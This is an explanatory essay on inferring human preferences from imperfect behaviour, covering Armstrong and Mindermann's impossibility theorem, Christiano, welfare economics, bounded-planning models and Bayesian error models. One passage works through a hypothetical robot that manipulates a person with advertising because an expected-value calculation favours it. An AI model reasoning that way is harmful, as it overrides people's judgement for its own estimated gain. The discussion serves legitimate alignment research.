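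### Why preferring simpler hypotheses does not rescue the inference

People usually try to get around a result like this with Occam's razor, the principle of giving simpler hypotheses more probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute her policy by applying p to R. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
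2. A short program can turn her policy into any of three "degenerate" pairs. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns her policy. The second has a reward that pays 1 whenever she does what she in fact does and 0 otherwise, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs in the second, so that the planner takes the lowest reward.
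3. All three are therefore within a small constant of the lowest complexity that any compatible pair can have.

None of these pairs is useful to a robot designed to help her. According to the first, she wants nothing. According to the second, she wants whatever she does, so a chess player who loses her queen by mistake wanted to lose it. The third implies that she always chooses the worst available action by her own standards.

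They also prove that simplicity cannot clearly separate a reward from its opposite. If (p, R) is the correct pair of planner and reward, and −p is the planner that responds to any reward as p would to its negative, then (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour. The two pairs are also almost equally simple, because describing the second takes little more than two extra minus signs.

Both results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning those that can express operations like negation briefly. They also show only that the bad pairs are close to the simplest, which does not yet mean that Occam's razor would choose them over a sensible pair. That would require any pair matching our own judgements about her rationality to be noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture, and they support it with three informal arguments:

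- **Measuring the biases.** A sensible pair has to say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- **Disagreement about rationality.** Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and even in one person before and after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore seems to contain information that is not in her behaviour.
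- **Past failure.** People have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. Her behaviour is complex too, so the arguments work only if the sensible pair is more complex than the shortest program that generates that behaviour. If brains represent goals and pursue them imperfectly, that program might contain something close to the sensible pair, and Occam's razor would then favour the pair. The long search is also weak evidence, since physicists still trust simplicity as a guide even though they have no complete theory yet.

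However, the comparison with physics fails when two theories make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, considers two versions of general relativity that no data could distinguish. A physicist can use either one, because they give the same answers. But it matters whether a robot serves R or −R, because serving one means working against the other.

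The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so if the reversal adds ten bits, the robot will favour the correct pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the size and direction of that advantage depend on the programming language, and in a language built around minimising, the reversed pair could be shorter. In ordinary science the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, because false theories make false predictions. Here both pairs predict the behaviour perfectly, so more evidence doesn't change the odds between them.

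Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't rule out degenerate pairs. Penalising only complex rewards, or only complex planners, doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has either a trivially simple reward or a trivially simple planner.

### Christiano's "easy" problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without proving a theorem. He imagines a robot with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The robot only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants, but he thinks even this problem is wide open.

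Better predictions of a person's behaviour do not help the robot identify her mistakes. A perfect model of a chess player reproduces all her moves, including the blunders. To play better than she does, a robot acting on her behalf must know which of her moves to keep. That information comes from the model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, because it scores models by how well they predict, and two models can predict the same moves but classify different ones as blunders.

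Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing all of human behaviour. He also warns against looking for whatever the brain is "really" optimising, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want help with.

The theorem relies on allowing absurd planners, such as the perfectly anti-rational agent, but Christiano's argument still applies after we rule them out. We would still have to say which of an ordinary person's decisions were errors. Christiano has not proved that the problem is insoluble, though. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, likewise claims only that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule for inferring people's values from observations of them. He adds that such a rule could be short even if the values themselves are complicated.

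Christiano also accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists face this problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Their traditional method, revealed preference, assumes that people choose what is best for them. But if people make systematic mistakes, economists have to decide which choices still count as evidence of welfare.

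Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that even the traditional method needs more than choices. Suppose a person's happiness depends on what options she had as well as on what she gets. She might be happiest if a painful death were unavoidable, yet choose cake over death whenever she has both options. No choice she makes could refute this, because she can only choose when she has options. We reject the idea by relying on common sense, an assumption that her behaviour cannot test.

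They then show how much can be learned from the modest assumption that the value a woman places on money does not depend on how a coin lands. After seeing three heads in a row, she chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. With a fair coin, her bet pays $102.50 on average and the other pays $105. After three tails, she again chooses the bet with the lower average, this time one that favours heads. When she has seen no flips, she chooses the bet with the higher average. If she cares only about the average payout, she must think after three heads that the chance of tails is more than about 54 per cent. She is committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

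An observer who knows her mistake can also infer her tastes. Suppose that after three heads she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, the outcome she expects, so she must prefer oranges. An observer who insisted that she was rational would have to conclude that she likes betting against streaks, and couldn't tell which fruit she preferred.

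Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, extend the method to people's mistakes about themselves. In their example, a person bets on what she will order later. She bets on a full meal if she is hungry now and on an appetiser if she is full now, but her actual order depends only on how hungry she is when she orders. If she prefers more money to less, her bets show that she mispredicts her own choices. The method works in both examples because the person's beliefs can be compared with a fact.

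Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the gambler's case, if we treat the earlier flips as irrelevant, this rule can't rank the two bets, because she takes one after three heads and the other when she has seen no flips. Discarding "suspect" choices, made when something impaired her attention or reasoning, can let the rule rank more options, but deciding which choices are suspect takes evidence or judgement from outside the choices. The basic rule also never ranks a rejected option above the one she chose, so a robot that followed it would not correct a mistake she makes every time.

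Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people have underlying preferences that could be recovered by removing their mistakes. They argue that economists who try to "purify" preferences treat each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

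One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we cannot tell from this which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues also ask us to imagine Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria if it is prominently displayed. They then ask whether the cake's position would still affect someone just like Joe but with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and perfect self-control. They argue that it is wrong to attribute such choices to faulty reasoning, so there is no reason to expect that better reasoning would give Joe one fixed preference.

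If they are right, there may be no true reward for the mug. This differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in which a true reward exists but the robot cannot distinguish it from the others that fit the behaviour. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent, by grounding it in structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. But coherence alone does not determine the mug's value, since a person who always valued it at $3.12 would be as coherent as one who always valued it at $7.12.

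### What the theorem leaves standing

People nonetheless recognise each other's mistakes every day. Even Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than she needs to for exactly the same energy has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people's judgements often match, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

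The theorem is consistent with people widely agreeing about which actions are mistakes, and a robot can learn from that agreement. But if the robot asks people which actions were mistakes, their answers are also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could produce those answers from any reward, so the robot's designers still have to build in the assumption that the answers are evidence about mistakes.

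A second reply is that some ambiguities don't affect what the robot should do. If the robot can't tell whether the woman who picks A prefers it or has no preference, it loses nothing by giving her A. The third explanation is that she is anti-rational and prefers B. If that preference would be just as strong, A is still the better choice as long as she is more likely to prefer A than B.

Other ambiguities do affect what a robot should do. Goldin and Reck (2018) note in *Rationalizations and Mistakes* that economists can explain much apparently irrational behaviour by adding a cost of making decisions to their models, but this cost may or may not be a real loss to the person. Suppose a woman stays in a poor savings plan rather than fill in a form to switch to a better one. If filling in the form would distress her more than the better plan would benefit her, the robot should leave her alone,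 but if she is just putting it off, the robot should help her switch.

A robot can act on a reward function it considers unlikely if that function assigns a high enough value to the action. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can manipulate people, for example through advertising. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert may now really want it, or the advert may have overridden her judgement. Her behaviour fits both explanations. Suppose the robot gives the first explanation a probability of only 2 per cent, and leaving her alone is worth 10 either way. Manipulating her into wanting something very easy to provide is worth 1,000 if the new want is genuine and nothing if it is not. The expected value of manipulating her is therefore 20, so the robot does it.

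The best reply is that modest assumptions can rule out many planner-reward pairs, and the theorem does not refute this. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will let a learner infer the rest from data. If we assume that the woman who picks A has some preference and is not anti-rational, only one of the three explanations remains. Boltzmann rationality is a stronger assumption and gives a more precise answer. If she picks A 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, A must be worth 1 more to her than B.

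Degenerate pairs can be combined, so banning them one at a time is not enough. A hybrid pair might treat her as wanting nothing on weekdays and as wanting whatever she does at weekends. A useful assumption has to specify how her wants lead to her actions, and if it is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong reward. Researchers can check such an assumption by studying people on tasks where the reward is already known, an approach described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). The coin bets and the energy tariffs offer a similar check, because anyone can look up the probabilities and prices. The mug has no comparable fact to check against, so whoever chooses the assumption also decides whether $3.12 or $7.12 was the mistake.

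## What lets a learner tell a mistake from a preference?

Any reward function is consistent with a person's behaviour under some account of how she plans, so a robot needs more than her behaviour to identify any of her actions as a mistake. It could start with a list of errors that psychologists have found in people, or with a limit on how far ahead she plans. It could also learn her errors from tasks where her goal is already known, focus on decisions that turn out right or wrong, or use what she says as well as what she does. Each approach gives the robot a model of the person but rests on an assumption that someone has to check in another way.

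### Writing the errors down in advance

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) started with two familiar errors, having false beliefs and making plans that are later abandoned. They modelled abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 now. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when it becomes available on day 30.

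A "naive" agent expects to stick to her plan, while a "sophisticated" one predicts that she will be tempted and plans around it. In the paper's example, Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

A simple wish for donuts doesn't explain Alice's walk, because an identical branch of the shop was closer to where she started. If she is naive, she must value the café more than donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist donuts at the shop door. The main alternative is that her choices are very random. If Beth passes a closed noodle shop on her walk, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

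The program weighs such explanations by treating the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness as unknown, along with whether she is naive or sophisticated, and using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every combination. In one test, the same person went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

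When Evans and colleagues showed these three walks to 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The program was similarly unsure, but this agreement doesn't show that either was right. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

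Their other experiments show how much the explanation depends on background knowledge. They told 120 people that the walker was well informed and showed them two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café. These people rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 people saw a single walk with no background and wrote their own explanations, mentioning false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly. People couldn't infer a weakness for donuts from a single walk, even though they know what such a weakness is like.

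This approach can find only the errors that someone has listed. If the person has some other bias, the program must attribute its effects to noise, to a listed error, or to something the person wants.

### Planning that stops too soon

A person with accurate beliefs and steady wishes can still fail, because planning takes effort. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who searches for a plan up to a limit, carries out the most promising partial plan she has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random from one search to the next. A Boltzmann-rational person, by contrast, values every action correctly and errs only when she acts.

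One test game is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key can open only one door. A player who wants the blue gem needs to collect two keys from the bottom of the maze. Instead, she uses the first key she finds on a door that brings her closer to the gem, and gets stuck.

No perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would open that door, so a robot that expected perfect planning would rule out the blue gem. Suppose instead that it expects a hasty player to open the door 60 per cent of the time if she wants the blue gem, and 5 per cent of the time if she wants the red or the yellow one. If the three gems were equally likely beforehand, opening the door raises the probability that she wants the blue one to 86 per cent. The robot can then conclude that she wants the blue gem and that opening the door was a mistake.

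The researchers' program keeps many guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It gives less weight to guesses that her moves contradict, and extends a plan only when she gets past the end of it. This saves a lot of computing because the program never has to solve the whole maze for every gem. It took 0.86 seconds per move on average, compared with 154 seconds for a standard program that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

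Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the player's goal during ten games, six of which involved a poor or failed plan. The program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human guess. The correlation was 0.51 for a Boltzmann-rational comparison program, even though the researchers gave it the moves in advance. In one game, the player picks up a key, then turns back to fetch another that she needs for the blue gem. People took this as a sign that she wanted the blue gem, but the comparison program still gave the yellow one a higher probability, because a Boltzmann-rational player quite often undoes her own moves.

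Three quarters of the way through a game in the maze, the new program's best guess was right 74 per cent of the time. The standard program did no better than chance, at 33 per cent, mainly because it had not finished its calculations. The comparison program that was given the moves in advance scored 80 per cent. These tests also favoured the new program, since many of the simulated players planned in the way it assumed. A fairer test used five volunteers. The new program guessed their goals correctly 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks.

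The program also started with a short list of sensible goals: three gems in the maze, five words in the block game and at most 20 goals in any test. Getting stuck behind a door was not on the list, so the program could not mistake it for the player's goal. People's goals outside a game don't come as a short list, and anyone who writes one decides in advance which outcomes count as failures.

### Learning the errors from data

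Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still finishes late. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. But a robot that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to explain why they tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming a list of them.

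The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what the person will do from a map and a reward function. To infer an unknown reward, they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted actions matched the real ones.

The impossibility theorem applies to learned planners too, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not exclude a perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite reward, so they tried two ways of ruling her out:

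- **Some known rewards.** The network learns how the person plans from 7,000 tasks where the researchers know her reward. It then infers her reward in 1,000 others.
- **Near-optimal behaviour.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner. It then adjusts its planning and its estimates of the rewards together, using 8,000 tasks where nobody tells it the reward.

The tasks were random mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Twelve kinds of simulated people walked through them. Some were perfect planners, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random noise. The robot's score is the share of the possible true reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the reward the robot had inferred.

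| How the network came to model the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Trained on a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The network in the last row was the best at predicting behaviour, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. When the walkers were perfect planners, it predicted 72 per cent of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started from a perfect planner. These results support Christiano's argument that a robot can predict a person's actions well without knowing which of them serve her goals.

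Learning the planner also lowered the score for some walkers. When the walkers were perfect planners, an exact calculation based on near-perfect planning scored 98.1 per cent, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9 per cent. The exact calculation also did better for walkers who gave in to temptation but made no random slips, with 96.1 per cent against 91.1, although its assumption about them was wrong. The researchers suggest that finding the best square is often enough in these mazes, and that many biased walkers still reach it. But when otherwise perfect walkers made random slips, the exact calculation scored only 8.7 per cent, and the network 91.4. Shah and colleagues conclude that for now robots need a compromise between learning people's errors from data and building in what psychologists already know.

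Known rewards are easy to arrange in an experiment, because the experimenter can tell people what to aim for. It is harder to know whether people make the same mistakes when nobody has set them a goal. The researchers call their assumption about similar tasks strong, and expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

A building game in Minecraft is a much larger example of a task with known goals. In *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues point out that earlier assistance games had about ten possible rewards or fewer. Their game has about 10^400 possible goals, far too many for any program to consider one by one. Their program AssistanceZero handles this by extending AlphaZero, which plays board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. It adds a network that predicts the human's actions and the reward, so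 the assistant can plan ahead without knowing what she is building.

In simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues found that AssistanceZero could help with goals it had not seen before, and that it did better than assistants that learned by imitation or by trial and error without planning. It worked best with human models that combined imitation with a planning search, a combination similar to the compromise that Shah and colleagues recommend. Imitation can reproduce a builder's habits, including her bad ones, and the search adds the assumption that she is trying to finish the house.

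The assistant can save a player work just by finishing a wall she has clearly started, so its success with real players doesn't show that it recognised their mistakes.

### Decisions that turn out right or wrong

A doctor in an emergency room must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The patient either is having one or is not, so one decision is correct, even if the doctor can't be sure which. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove that an observer can learn more about the doctor's values from uncertain cases like this one than from clear ones.

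Let q be the probability of a heart attack, given what the doctor can see. Suppose treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, missing a heart attack incurs a loss of 1 − c, and correct decisions incur no loss. The expected loss is then c(1 − q) for treating and (1 − c)q for not treating, so treating is at least as good whenever q is at least c. If the doctor treats patients whose risk is above 20 per cent and sends the others home, then c is 0.2, so she considers missing a heart attack four times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

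If every test gave a definite answer, q would always be 0 or 1. All competent doctors would then make the same decisions, and an observer could not learn c from any number of decisions. But if the patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough, by Laidlaw and Russell's formula, to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. The observer learns c mostly from decisions about patients whose risk is close to the doctor's threshold, and so needs more decisions if such patients are rare.

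The method can also handle a doctor who systematically ignores some of the evidence. Suppose she considers only blood pressure and heart rate, and sends home a patient whose heart trace clearly shows an attack. An observer who assumed she had read the trace would conclude that she hardly minds missing heart attacks. An observer who knew that she ignores the trace would estimate the patient's risk from blood pressure and heart rate alone, and compare her decisions with that estimate. This gives the right value of c and shows that sending the patient home was a mistake by her own standards.

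If the observer doesn't know what she ignores, it has to consider several possibilities. It can still find c under an extra technical condition, but doubling the precision then takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

The observer does have to know what kind of error to look for. Laidlaw and Russell show that if it knows only that her decisions are close to the best on average, it can't identify c even with unlimited data. The second assumption Shah and colleagues tried was that a person is close to optimal. Starting from a perfect planner worked well in their mazes, but that assumption alone doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the right reward.

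Laidlaw and Russell proved these results as theorems and did not test them on real doctors. The theorems assume that the observer knows the true probabilities, and that the doctor minimises expected loss as far as her limited evidence allows. They also assume that she would always rather be right than wrong, which excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die. Few people would dispute that last assumption in an emergency room.

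### Corrections, comparisons and statements

People also reveal what they want by pushing a robot's arm aside, picking the better of two plans, giving instructions or switching the robot off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* proposes a way to treat all of these as evidence about one reward. For each kind of behaviour, the robot needs to know which options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's own actions.

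When a person switches a robot off, she chooses to have it stay where it is rather than carry on, so the robot can infer that she probably prefers it to stay there. If she tells it not to go into the water, standing still would satisfy the instruction, but the robot can reason that she would have asked it to stand still if she wanted that. Praise and criticism are less direct. Studies have found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so criticism is evidence that she prefers what she expected to what it did, which may still have been quite good.

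The robot uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate the probability of each of these choices, giving each choice its own β, and multiplies the probabilities. This can help expose mistakes, because a person may be bad at one kind of task and good at another. Someone who steers a robot arm clumsily may still be able to tell which of two finished movements she prefers. The robot can also choose what to ask for. In the paper's experiments, demonstrations were the most useful evidence at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for refining the estimate.

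However, multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors are independent once the reward is fixed. If she wrongly believes that a floor is slippery, she will steer around it, prefer routes that avoid it and tell the robot to keep off it. The robot will count one false belief as three separate pieces of evidence about what she wants. The same problem can arise when people train a language model by comparing its answers. If they all tend to prefer longer answers for a bad reason, more comparisons will raise the probability assigned to the wrong reward.

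The robot may also be wrong about which options the human had. If she never noticed the off switch but the robot thinks she could have used it, the robot will take her inaction as approval.

### Why a known bias can reveal more than perfect choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that when a robot knows exactly how a person goes wrong, she is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational person would be.

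A perfect chooser who prefers A to B always picks A, whether it is slightly or much better, so her choices never show how strongly she prefers it. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A about 52 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.1 more to her, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more. How often she mistakenly picks B therefore shows how strongly she prefers A. The researchers prove that in some problems of this kind, the reward can be inferred completely from Boltzmann-rational choices but not at all from perfect ones.

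Systematic errors can also help a learner infer a person's reward. In a driving simulation, a driver with one of four possible rewards had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward she had. One who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged.

Chan and colleagues measured how much the robot learned by how far its uncertainty fell. Learning the reward completely would have reduced it by 1.39. The far-sighted driver's behaviour reduced it by only 0.004, while the short-sighted driver's reduced it by 0.70, about as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

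They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. The eight included optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control, which makes people overestimate how far they can influence random events. For every kind except a bias in how people weigh gains against losses, the robot learned more from at least one strength of the error than from perfect planning. Many other strengths made learning worse, so the experiment shows that a known bias can help the robot learn, but not that people's actual biases do.

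An error helps the learner only if it makes people with different rewards behave differently. Someone who always takes the option on the left is easy to predict, but reveals nothing about what she wants. An informative error is similar to teaching in the office-supplies game, where the human gave up a little reward to tell the robot more. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. But a robot with the wrong model of the error can end up worse off than if it had learned nothing, and in these tests the researchers told their robot the exact bias.

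### The dieter and the cake

If a woman on a diet eats a slice of cake after dinner, a robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational and sees nothing else will conclude that she probably prefers eating the cake to leaving it.

Hyperbolic discounting gives the robot another way to explain her choice. Suppose she gets 10 units of pleasure while eating the cake and 15 units of regret one step later, and k is 1. At the table, the regret counts for only 7.5, so eating has a net value of 2.5 and she eats. Ten steps earlier, the pleasure was worth 0.91 and the regret 1.25, so she planned not to eat it. If the robot also saw her leave cake off her shopping list that morning, it could infer that she gave in to temptation.

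If the learner saw only the woman eating cake, it couldn't tell whether she regretted it. It also needs a reason to treat her shopping list, rather than her eating, as the guide to what she values. Evans and colleagues treat her preferences without discounting as the ones that matter, but someone who thought the pleasure of the moment deserved extra weight could call the shopping list the mistake.

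The limited-planning model becomes useful if the robot knows what she did earlier. Perhaps she skipped lunch to lose weight, without thinking ahead to how hungry she would be by evening. Eating the cake would then be the result of a failed plan, like using the key on the wrong door. The robot can reach this conclusion only if losing weight is on its list of possible goals.

A robot might learn a person's errors from other tasks, such as games for money in which she takes small early prizes instead of waiting for larger ones. It could then explain her eating cake as the same kind of error, as long as she makes decisions about food the way she does about money. Without such tasks, a robot that assumed she was close to optimal would be more likely to conclude that she likes cake, especially if she ate it every evening.

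Laidlaw and Russell's method works only when there is a fact the person could be right or wrong about. Suppose she is allergic to nuts and can't tell whether a cake contains any. If she eats cakes when the risk is low and refuses them when it is higher, her threshold shows how she weighs a treat against an allergic reaction. If she then ate a cake despite a warning on its label, the robot could identify that as a mistake by her own standards. But no fact about the cake determines whether breaking her diet was a mistake, so the method can't show whether it was.

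She may also have asked the robot on Monday to keep cake away from her. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that eating the cake is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less to her than leaving it. If it assumes β = 1 for what she eats and β = 3 for what she asks for, her request outweighs her action, and it concludes with 88 per cent confidence that she would be better off without the cake. If it swaps the two values of β, its confidence falls to 12 per cent. The robot can't tell from her request and the empty plate which values of β are right.

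Finally, suppose the robot knows she is short-sighted. If she eats the cake, it learns little about how much she values the diet, because she would probably have eaten the cake even if the diet mattered to her. It would learn much more if she refused, since a short-sighted person would turn down cake only if she cared a great deal about the diet or didn't much like cake.

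## Can uncertainty about the true reward coexist with ordinary Bayesian updating?

Yes, provided that the robot treats her errors as something it has to learn along with her reward. It starts with a joint prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of a reward parameter θ and an error model b. An error model describes how a person with a given reward tends to choose, mistakes included. When the robot sees her choices, it updates every combination at once by Bayes' rule:

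P(θ, b | choices) ∝ P(θ, b) × P(choices | θ, b).

To find out how likely each θ is, it adds up the posterior probabilities over all the error models.

This calculation doesn't require her behaviour to match her values. She might prefer tea but keep picking coffee, and that combination loses probability only if others predict her choices better. The program that weighed a weakness for donuts against a liking for them worked the same way.

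### Ten cups of coffee

Suppose a woman picks coffee over tea ten mornings in a row. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her preferring coffee and her preferring tea. Whichever she prefers, it also assigns equal probability to two error models. If she is "reliable", she picks the drink she prefers 90 per cent of the time. If she acts from "habit", she picks coffee 90 per cent of the time, even if she prefers tea.

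| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of ten coffees in a row | After ten coffees | After she then picks tea with the habit interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers coffee, reliable | 25% | 35% | 33% | 9% |
| Prefers coffee, habit | 25% | 35% | 33% | 9% |
| Prefers tea, reliable | 25% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Prefers tea, habit | 25% | 35% | 33% | 82% |

After ten coffees, the probability that she prefers coffee is 2/3. It was already 64 per cent after the first cup, and it will never pass 2/3 however often she repeats the choice. Three explanations remain, and they all predict coffee equally well, so another cup doesn't change the odds between them. The robot's probability that she acts from habit has also risen, from 1/2 to 2/3.

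A robot that never considered habit as an explanation would be 90 per cent sure that the person prefers coffee after one cup. After ten, it would put the odds against tea at about 3.5 billion to one. Both robots apply Bayes' rule correctly, and they disagree only because one considered habit and the other did not.

Now suppose she stays at a hotel, where the robot expects any habit to be interrupted. Under either error model, she will pick the drink she prefers 90 per cent of the time. If she picks tea on the first morning, the probability that she prefers tea rises from 1/3 to about 82 per cent, and the probability that she had a habit rises to 91 per cent. After five hotel mornings with four teas and one coffee, the robot would be 99.7 per cent sure that she prefers tea. The robot without the habit hypothesis would treat the first tea as a slip, and after seeing it would still put the odds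 on coffee at hundreds of millions to one.

How much uncertainty remains after the ten coffees depends on the prior. If the robot starts with probability h that she acts from habit, its probability that she prefers coffee settles at 1/(1 + h). A robot that starts with h at 1 per cent ends up 99 per cent sure that she prefers coffee, while one that starts with h at 90 per cent ends up only 53 per cent sure. Seeing her repeat the same choice never brings the two robots' estimates closer together, but seeing her choose in a different situation can.

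Her drinking tea in the hotel helps the robot learn her preference only because the robot assumes that she follows it there. Someone else might think that she drinks tea in hotels because hotel coffee is bad. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some assumption of this kind has to come from outside her behaviour.

The robot must also keep each error model fixed from one morning to the next. If it instead averages the two models first, a tea-lover has a 50 per cent chance of picking coffee on any morning. Raising that figure to the tenth power would lead the robot to conclude that she is 99.7 per cent likely to prefer coffee. This calculation assumes that she tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to act from habit, so it treats a bias as noise that averages out.

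Being unsure gives the robot a reason to gather more evidence. If it had to permanently pick one drink for her after the ten coffees, it would be right two times in three, but seeing one hotel breakfast first would raise that to nine times in ten.

However, this works only if some evidence could settle the question. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose utility function depends on a coin that someone flipped in a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. If the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave as if it had a single, certain utility function. Similarly, if nothing could ever interrupt the woman's habit, the robot would maximise a fixed mixture of the two possible rewards, with the coffee-lover's weighted twice as heavily as the tea-lover's, and it would gain nothing by continuing to watch her. This also affects whether it would still let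 her overrule it.

### A robot that predicts her correctly and still misreads her

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell spoke about CIRL at a colloquium series held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Participants welcomed the idea and looked for cases where it would fail. They accepted that the robot's beliefs would still move towards the right reward if the human's choices were noisy or slightly biased. But they found three cases where the robot goes wrong despite correctly predicting what the human will do, because it interprets her actions as if she were playing the game optimally.

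In one case, a human offered two options at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The robot can offer her any two, or all three for a penalty of 1. It knows that A is worth 0, and thinks B and C are equally likely to be worth 10 and 5 or 5 and 10, respectively. It offers B and C, because an optimal human would take whichever is worth 10. She takes B, as the robot's model of her behaviour predicted, and the robot concludes that B is worth 10.

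The correct likelihood removes this false update. She takes B from this pair under either hypothesis, so her choice has probability 1 in both cases and the odds stay even. The robot also now expects a reward of 7.5 from the offer instead of 10, the same as it would get by offering A and C, since she would then take C. It still doesn't know whether B or C is better, and it can't learn this from her choice. But the participants wanted a robot that would remain uncertain here, so that it would keep looking for other signs of what she prefers.

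The same correction works when a human wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot knows she needs a hint but interprets her behaviour as if she could have solved the puzzle alone. When she gives up, it concludes that she didn't want to solve it, so it never gives a hint if doing so carries any penalty.

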